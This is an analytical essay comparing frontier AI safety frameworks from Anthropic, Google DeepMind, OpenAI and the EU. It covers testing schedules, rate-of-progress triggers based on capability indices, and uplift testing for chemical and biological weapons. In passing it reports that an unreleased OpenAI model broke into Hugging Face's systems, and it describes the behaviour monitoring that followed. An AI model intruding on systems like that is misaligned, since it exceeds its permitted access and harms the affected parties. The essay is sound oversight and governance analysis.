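*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped devise such policies with METR, says their first goal is to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A rule that blocks training until a safeguard exists gives staff a deadline. To create that urgency, Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals, which it grades publicly but does not treat as binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, values the added transparency but notes that Anthropic's reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company will not keep, but worries that other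 developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several revisions changed the wording of a threshold, including the one for automated research, which a doubling of the pace of AI progress can trigger and which the company said in November it had met. A developer that learns more about a risk should revise its thresholds, and Anthropic logs each change. But frequent revision makes successive assessments hard to compare and lets a company move a threshold as a model approaches it. Version 3.4 still seems to be current in early December 2026, although UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in November Anthropic was considering another update to preserve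 human control over model development.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the most explicit alert thresholds. Its action thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Staff run early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to signal when a model may reach a critical level before the next evaluation. An alert leads to a response plan, which can include further tests and stronger safeguards.

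In April 2026 the company added an earlier tier, called Tracked Capability Levels. Like the lowest surveillance tier for aneurysms, such a tier provides a formal reason to watch for a problem and prepare for it before an alert.

The right height for an alert threshold depends on when the next test is. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a sixfold growth trigger for testing, which let staff work out how much room to leave. In 2025 the company replaced the trigger with a general intention to test its most powerful models regularly. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. It sets no maximum interval between tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether an alert would come early enough.

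### OpenAI's levels and the unfinished rewrite

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains Critical as the ability, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

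The levels differ mainly in when safeguards are due. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. This makes sense if a Critical model could do harm from inside the company, but it shortens the time available to respond. OpenAI may discover that a model is Critical only after training it, when the safeguards should already have been in place during training.

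The 2025 version has no fixed testing interval and drops the earlier trigger of twofold growth. It calls for testing models before major releases. It also calls for testing agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that are a large step up in capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

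In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month earlier, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has described parts of its new practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research in isolated systems, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review assesses whether the model and its safeguards are together adequate for the access the model will get.

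Such reviews tie testing to exposure, so a check comes before the risk increases, but they don't cover growth within a stage. A model that has been public for a year may have gained new tools and better prompts without moving to another stage. The older time limits were meant to catch this kind of growth.

OpenAI has also added continuous monitoring of its models' behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost at about 20%. Because the system monitors behaviour rather than capability, it may catch a model that attacks another computer, but it can't show that a well-behaved model could carry out such an attack.

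### The EU Code of Practice and California's rule

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and has rules for most parts of a monitoring schedule.

Companies must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points that they choose and must justify. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, users' access, the compute a model uses to answer, or the tools available to it. If these tests or later incidents raise concerns, the company must assess the model more broadly or deeply. Even without such concerns, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

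Each company also defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must estimate when its models will reach the higher tiers. A regulator could use that estimate to set a decision date for new safeguards, as the Environment Agency does for the Thames Barrier. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail, but doesn't specify its size.

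After releasing a model, a company must revise its report on it when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because new tools have made the model more capable. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. It must review its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework is adequate.

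The Code has both a calendar limit and event triggers, and an outside body receives the results. Its weakness is that companies can choose their own trigger points, so two signatories could test at very different rates. The public would have trouble finding out, since the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The rule covers the period before release, but it doesn't require new tests.

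### The parts side by side

| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored quantity | No single one: judgement from tests and other evidence | Early warning evaluations and other evidence | Capability in three areas, from automated tests and deeper studies | Capabilities, with other measures if useful |
| Tiers | Four thresholds, described in words | Tracked, then Critical Capability Levels | High and Critical | Chosen by the company, at least one not yet reached |
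| Interval | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum | Trigger points chosen by the company; reports on top models every 6 months |
| Off-cycle trigger | Release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days after finding greater risk in an internal one | New capabilities or a material gain in performance | Large step up in an agent's capability, or a major change in how people can use a model | Grounds to think the case for accepting the risk has failed |
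| Safety buffer | No figure | Alert threshold, no general figure | No figure | Required, no figure |
| Response | Planned safeguards and a published case for continuing | Response plan, then safeguards | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Company leadership, with board oversight | The company, which reports to the AI Office |

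None of the four schedules has a numerical safety buffer like the 1.0 cm in the aneurysm programme, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough.

The companies also make the decisions about their own models. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects much of the board, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The landfill operator that chooses its own scientist has a similar conflict of interest, but the state sets the operator's tests and deadlines.

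### What two comparisons of twelve frameworks found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, groups passages from twelve companies' policies by topic, including the timing and frequency of tests, thresholds, security, elicitation and the conditions for halting development. The policies broadly agree that a single test before release is not enough, but they differ in how firmly they commit to dates. Naver, a South Korean company, plans tests every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Microsoft checks for early signs of dangerous capability during and after the main training run and before deployment, and at least every six months to allow for later improvements. Other policies leave more to judgement. METR's comparison is a good guide to what companies have written, but it does not grade them or check whether they comply.

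*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so part of the problem is that the best practices are scattered across different frameworks. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said at what capability it would pause development.

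The graders look for a commitment to run evaluations both as effective compute grows and at fixed time intervals. Anthropic's 2025 policy included both triggers, but its 2026 policy uses neither as a rule for when to test, so a score for the older policy is weak evidence about the current one.

The scores measure how closely the documents match the graders' idea of good practice. A company could ignore an excellent framework or test carefully under a vague one. No one has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer accidents, and such a link would be hard to detect with twelve companies and few serious incidents.

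### Fixed dates or flexible timing

Stelling and colleagues object to schedules under which a developer runs new tests only after it notices a jump in capability, because by then it may be too late. Such a rule is partly circular, since thorough tests are the main way to notice a jump. Until someone does, employees or customers may be using a model with the safeguards that suited its predecessor. And if better security takes six months to install, a developer that discovers the need for it on the day a model is finished must either run the model without it or leave the model unused until it is ready.

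Triggers based on compute partly avoid the problem, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins and can book tests in advance without having noticed anything. But compute predicts average performance much better than a particular skill, such as planning a cyberattack. A compute trigger also needs a time limit to catch later improvements.

Developers have a serious case for flexible schedules. Thorough tests take experts weeks, and a fixed date may fall just before a better test is ready or require retesting a model that has hardly changed. No one has derived a twofold, fourfold or sixfold trigger from data on how fast dangerous skills grow. A company that keeps to such a number may feel safer than it is, and staff busy meeting deadlines have less time to investigate an odd result. Anthropic makes several of these points from experience.

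These arguments support letting developers test earlier or choose better tests, but they are a much weaker case for having no deadline. The bridge rules let inspectors come early when they see a reason to, but set a maximum interval between inspections. A developer could do the same with its most capable models, running automated tests frequently and a full assessment after a worrying result or a set period, whichever came first. The EU Code and Microsoft's policy already contain most of this arrangement. It would still fail if the automated tests were saturated or used too little elicitation, so the full assessment cannot depend on them alone.

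Commercial pressure is another reason to set a latest date for testing. A developer that delays a test can release its model sooner, or avoid a result that would require expensive safeguards. Anyone can see when a company misses a published deadline, as Anthropic's three-day overrun shows. If the rule is to test when capability has materially increased, the company can usually argue that the increase wasn't material.

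### Proposals for common limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently argued for rules that would also bind their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

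OpenAI's leaders want companies to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

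A common limit would weaken the argument that a careful company only falls behind its competitors by stopping. It would also require a measure that means the same thing in every laboratory, which perplexity does not yet do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

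## Capability indices and rate-of-progress triggers for AI

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, but outsiders can already use two other measures to track how fast AI models are improving in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete. A developer or regulator could base a rate trigger on either measure.

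### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) is too hard for weak models and too easy for strong ones. The research organisation Epoch AI covers a wider range of ability by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

The method, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, gives each model a capability *C*. It gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

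score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both sets.

The table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

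| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 150) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 165 | 82% | 18% |
| 180 | 95% | 50% |
| 195 | 99% | 82% |

Between 180 and 195 on the index, the easier benchmark is almost saturated, but scores on the harder one rise by 32 percentage points. The index therefore remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are still difficult, but the newest models' scores at the top of the scale depend heavily on those few benchmarks.

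The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. Differences between scores are more meaningful. If one company gains 30 points a year and another gains 15, the first is moving up the scale twice as fast. The formula can't be used to determine whether each point adds the same amount of useful ability.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score a week later. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress.

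Epoch AI has also compared four measures of capability, including its index, and found that progress clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can more easily train a model on problems that a computer can mark.

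### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. A horizon of 16 hours refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

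METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Suppose that each doubling in task length halves a model's odds of success. The odds are four to one at 80% success and one to one at 50%, so the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours.

METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

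A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months, about 3.2 in six months and about 10 in a year. A horizon of 27 hours would therefore reach about 48 hours by the next check on a three-monthly schedule, or 86 hours on a six-monthly one. With six-monthly checks, the alert threshold would have to be below a third of the action threshold, even before allowing for measurement error or lead time.

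### Why the time horizon is getting harder to measure

The first problem is a shortage of long tasks. In February 2026, METR explained that human contractors had needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind its original estimates. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of these tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few that remain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year.

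METR has since added harder tasks, but long tasks are expensive to build because each one takes skilled people days of work. The human comparison is also becoming less useful, because models in the November report usually matched or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Harder work could still distinguish between models, but people have to judge much of it because a computer can't check the results.

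Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

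OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) supports the first part of that argument. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models reach about the same success rate at 27 hours. The two figures come from different tasks, and OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's agents did improve quickly, from 23% in March. A planner who reads METR's horizon as the length of job a model can do at work will probably overestimate that length, but the horizon may still be a fair guide to the direction of change.

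### A trigger at five times the old pace

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a rate trigger that every developer could share. They looked for the least demanding rule that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already implicitly accepted for automated AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates of progress.

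Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal pace of progress. The paper treats it as equivalent to OpenAI's only in the amount of extra progress. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of normal progress, 12 more than usual, and a year at twice the normal pace produces 24 months, also 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold because it takes a more capable model to trigger it, so a company that accepts its own threshold should not object to this one.

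The rule has three steps. The first is to score each of a company's best models, preferably on the Epoch index. The second is to calculate the company's normal pace, *r*₀, from a fixed period in the past. The third is to calculate the pace of improvement up to the newest model:

*r* = (new score − earlier score) / (new date − earlier date)

The company crosses the threshold if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. If the previous best model is less than three months older than the new one, the calculation uses an earlier model instead. Without this step, a company that released a better model every two months could never cross the threshold, however fast it improved.

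Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before, so they compare Mythos with Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The last row shows what happens without the three-month minimum:

| Comparison | Scores | Days apart | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
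| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Mythos did not cross the fivefold limit on either comparison. Crossing it over 134 days would have required a score of about 175 instead of 161.

The scores are approximate because the researchers read them from a chart in Anthropic's documentation. If each of the four scores behind the 2.66 ratio could be off by one point in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4. An error of that size would not change the result for a fivefold limit, but it would matter a great deal for a limit of two or three.

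### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

It might seem natural to compare each year's progress with the year before. But steady acceleration would then never stand out. In this invented example, the pace increases by half every year:

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to previous year | Ratio to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 54 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
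| 5 | 81 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The company crosses a fivefold limit in year 5 if the baseline is fixed, but it would not cross even a twofold limit if the baseline moves, because each fast year raises the baseline for the next.

Informal comparisons can have the same flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, judged the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research to be in line with current trends. That is not very reassuring if the trend is one of accelerating progress, and two months later METR estimated that progress was accelerating.

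Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone as the baseline period. The longer period gives a more precise estimate, while 2024 alone probably gives a higher baseline, and so a less sensitive trigger, if progress had already sped up by then. With either period, a regulator would have to recalculate the baseline pace whenever the index gained new benchmarks or testers gave models better tools. Otherwise it would be comparing rates measured in different ways.

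### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic uses a lower limit but attaches more conditions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is reached if progress doubles company-wide or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

| Part | Fivefold trigger | Anthropic's doubling |
|---|---|---|
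| Measure | Epoch index or similar | Overall capabilities, with no set index |
| Baseline | The company's pace in a fixed past period | The pace expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace seen without it |
| Period | At least 3 months | No minimum, but the fastest past pace must span at least three model generations |
| Evidence that counts | Scores of finished models | Observed or expected progress |
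| Cause | No proof needed | Automation of research must plausibly account for much of the doubling |

To reach the threshold, progress must be double both baselines, and it must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. The April version of the policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, mentioned only the expected pace as a baseline and required only that further acceleration could follow. By July, Anthropic had made both conditions stricter.

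The Mythos ratio of 2.66 is well above two, but whether it shows a doubling depends on the baseline. At 43.6 points a year, Mythos represents a doubling only if the fastest extended pace without AI's help was below 21.8 points a year. The paper's baseline is 16.4, but that is the slope between two models. If the fastest stretch over three generations had been 25 points a year, the ratio would be 1.7. The calculation also covers less than five months and doesn't show what caused the jump, which might have come from an unusually large training run.

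METR has since examined a longer period with much better data, working with Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal scores, training records and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given other evidence as well, METR's best guess was that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

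The limit of two lies well inside that range, so the measurement can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The July models, which METR thought had plausibly crossed the threshold, raised the same problem. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No existing index can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A usable rule must therefore specify how confident a company has to be that it is below the limit, much as the probabilistic rule for aneurysms sets a tolerance for missed crossings.

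Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the observed evidence was already enough. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

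### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

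Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so if only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the desired speedup. She uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithms, which implies four to nine times as much labour. Because later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, she raises the labour estimate to about ten times, which she calls very uncertain.

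In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's estimate but lends it limited support. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR had criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions.

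The arithmetic still helps interpret more modest claims. A company that truthfully reports doubling its researchers' productivity is probably far below Anthropic's threshold.

### Noise, benchmark choice and release dates

The fivefold trigger should produce few false alarms from measurement error. At the baseline pace, a company gains about four points in three months, but it would have to gain more than 20 to cross the limit. An error of a point or two in each score would not close that gap.

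It does this by leaving a lot of real acceleration undetected. A company could improve at four times its old pace indefinitely and never cross the limit. The PSA rule in the ProtecT trial had a similar gap. A lower limit such as Anthropic's would catch a fourfold speedup, but its result depends much more on small errors and on the choice of baseline.

The choice of benchmarks affects both. Anthropic uses different tests to calculate its version of the Epoch index, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points to a chart on which Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index, even though it had reached the limit of METR's time-horizon tasks. Anthropic's own scores had Mythos improving at 2.66 times the earlier pace. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the Epoch index changes little with the choice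 of benchmarks, but that evidence comes from past models and may not hold for tests that Epoch has yet to add. A company that can choose both the index and the baseline can strongly influence the result, so someone else should set them in advance.

Release dates are even easier to manipulate. Suppose a company's new model scores 30 points more than one released four months earlier. That is a pace of 90 points a year, or 5.5 times the baseline in the Mythos calculation. If the company waits another month to release the same model, the pace drops to 72 points a year and the ratio to 4.4. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to stay below the limit.

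Internal models have already changed one estimate, though no one intended this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anyone relying on public models would have missed part of the acceleration as it happened.

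### Late warnings and uncertain causes

A score measures a model's ability only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. By the time the fivefold trigger can go off, the company has made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months and can use the new model to speed up work on the next one. If safeguards then take six months to install and the pace holds, the company makes another two and a half years of normal progress before they are ready. This is far too late for an alert threshold, but Anterola and colleagues accept the delay because they intend the rule as a minimum that no company should object to.

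Anthropic's policy lets it count expected progress, so it can act earlier, but outsiders have less to check. Zinner notes that the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. A forecast can also err in the company's favour, so a rule that allows expectations to trigger a response should not let optimistic expectations cancel a response that measurements support.

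The requirement about cause is harder to apply. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce the speedup, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR says its estimate could be too high because other factors may have contributed more than it allowed, the index favours tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently increased again and further automation may add to them.

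Outsiders can't resolve this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it gives companies their best excuse for withholding evidence about the condition that is hardest to verify.

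The cause of faster AI progress matters for forecasting because, if AI is doing the research, each better model may speed up the next, whereas a hiring spree eventually ends. The cause matters much less for setting a testing interval, since a model that improves twice as fast uses up the safety buffer twice as fast either way. Developers could therefore shorten their testing intervals as soon as measured progress speeds up, and consider the cause only when deciding whether to slow research.

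### What a general index leaves out

Neither measure shows how close a model is to a particular danger. A model can gain points by improving at mathematics and coding while its ability to help with a biological weapon stays the same, or the reverse. Opus 4.6 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's index, yet Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful in a trial of biological work. The trial was small, so the drop may have been due to chance, but someone looking only at the index would have inferred a clear increase in danger.

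Nobody has established which score on the Epoch index, or which time horizon, corresponds to a serious risk of harm. The same model is also more dangerous if its safeguards are weak or anyone can download it, though its score would be the same.

A general index is better suited to deciding when to run tests for particular dangers. A developer could, for example, repeat the tests after every five-point rise in its best model's score. It would then run them about every four months if scores rose 14 points a year, and about every two months at 28 points a year. Nobody would have to agree on what caused the acceleration before testing became more frequent. As with triggers based on compute, the developer would also need to set a maximum time between rounds of tests.

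## AI capabilities without an agreed scale

A developer can use a general index to decide when to test a model for a particular danger, but someone must then judge whether the results put the model past a threshold. The English aneurysm programme makes this kind of judgment by comparing a diameter with 5.5 cm. But there is no unit or instrument for measuring whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons, which is Anthropic's lower threshold for that danger.

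### What the amount of help depends on

Testers call the improvement that AI makes to people's performance *uplift*, and its size depends on who is using the model. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, several expert testers independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. In June, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of Claude Mythos 5 in chemistry testing, which seems to contradict the earlier conclusion. The findings could both be right, because a novice has more to learn but is also less likely to notice the model's mistakes.

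Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's biology threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, refers to the tools of 2021. In a trial, however, the people without AI use today's internet. If the internet has become more useful since 2023, the trial will understate how much the model adds to what people could do then.

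How much AI appears to help also depends on whether a test covers one step of a task or all of them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates help with knowledge from "real uplift", which includes the practical skill that people normally gain over years of laboratory work. If a novice has a 20% chance of getting through each step of a five-step task, the chance of completing all five is one in 3,125. If AI raises the chance at one step to 80%, the overall chance quadruples, to about one in 780. A test of that step alone would show a large improvement, even though probably nobody would finish a test of the whole task, with or without AI.

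Finally, how much help a model gives depends on its safeguards. Developers usually test for dangerous knowledge with a version of the model that has no safety training, to find the limit of what it can do. The public uses a version that refuses many requests, so only a test of that version would measure the help a stranger could get today.

Anthropic acknowledges in the April card that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. The upper threshold, for novel weapons, was worded too broadly. On a literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to expert teams, simply by making them more productive. By June Anthropic had reworded the threshold to depend on whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

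### Knowledge tests and whole tasks

Knowledge is the easiest part to test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions with images, human experts average 22%. Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Models could still improve, but they long ago passed the expert average, which is the only reference point on the scale. Nobody knows whether the difference between 48% and 58% matters for what a novice could do.

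The scores also depend on details of the test. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their order.

Anthropic's longer written tasks are closer to real work, and it treats a score above 0.80 on them as notable. These are the results on one of the two tasks:

| Model | Score | Above 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | Yes |
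| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | Yes |

Anthropic's models became much more capable over this period, but their test scores stayed near the threshold. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and left out small steps that earn marks. A rule based on this test alone would have reduced monitoring twice for models that were, if anything, more dangerous than their predecessors.

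Trials in real laboratories avoid that problem but have others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest of them, in which novices were randomly assigned to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI. Novices with AI did not complete the main sequence more often, but they started tasks more readily and got further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them.

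The trial is good evidence that high scores on knowledge tests can overstate practical help, but only weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a benefit. The results are also out of date, since participants used models from mid-2025 and developers had released better ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A trial that takes longer than the interval between models can't be the main trigger for safeguards on the next model.

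### Anthropic's series of expert trials

Written trials with experts are faster. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run an uplift trial of any kind. Anthropic later repeated one such trial often enough to produce a series, the closest equivalent in biology testing to successive scans of the same aneurysm.

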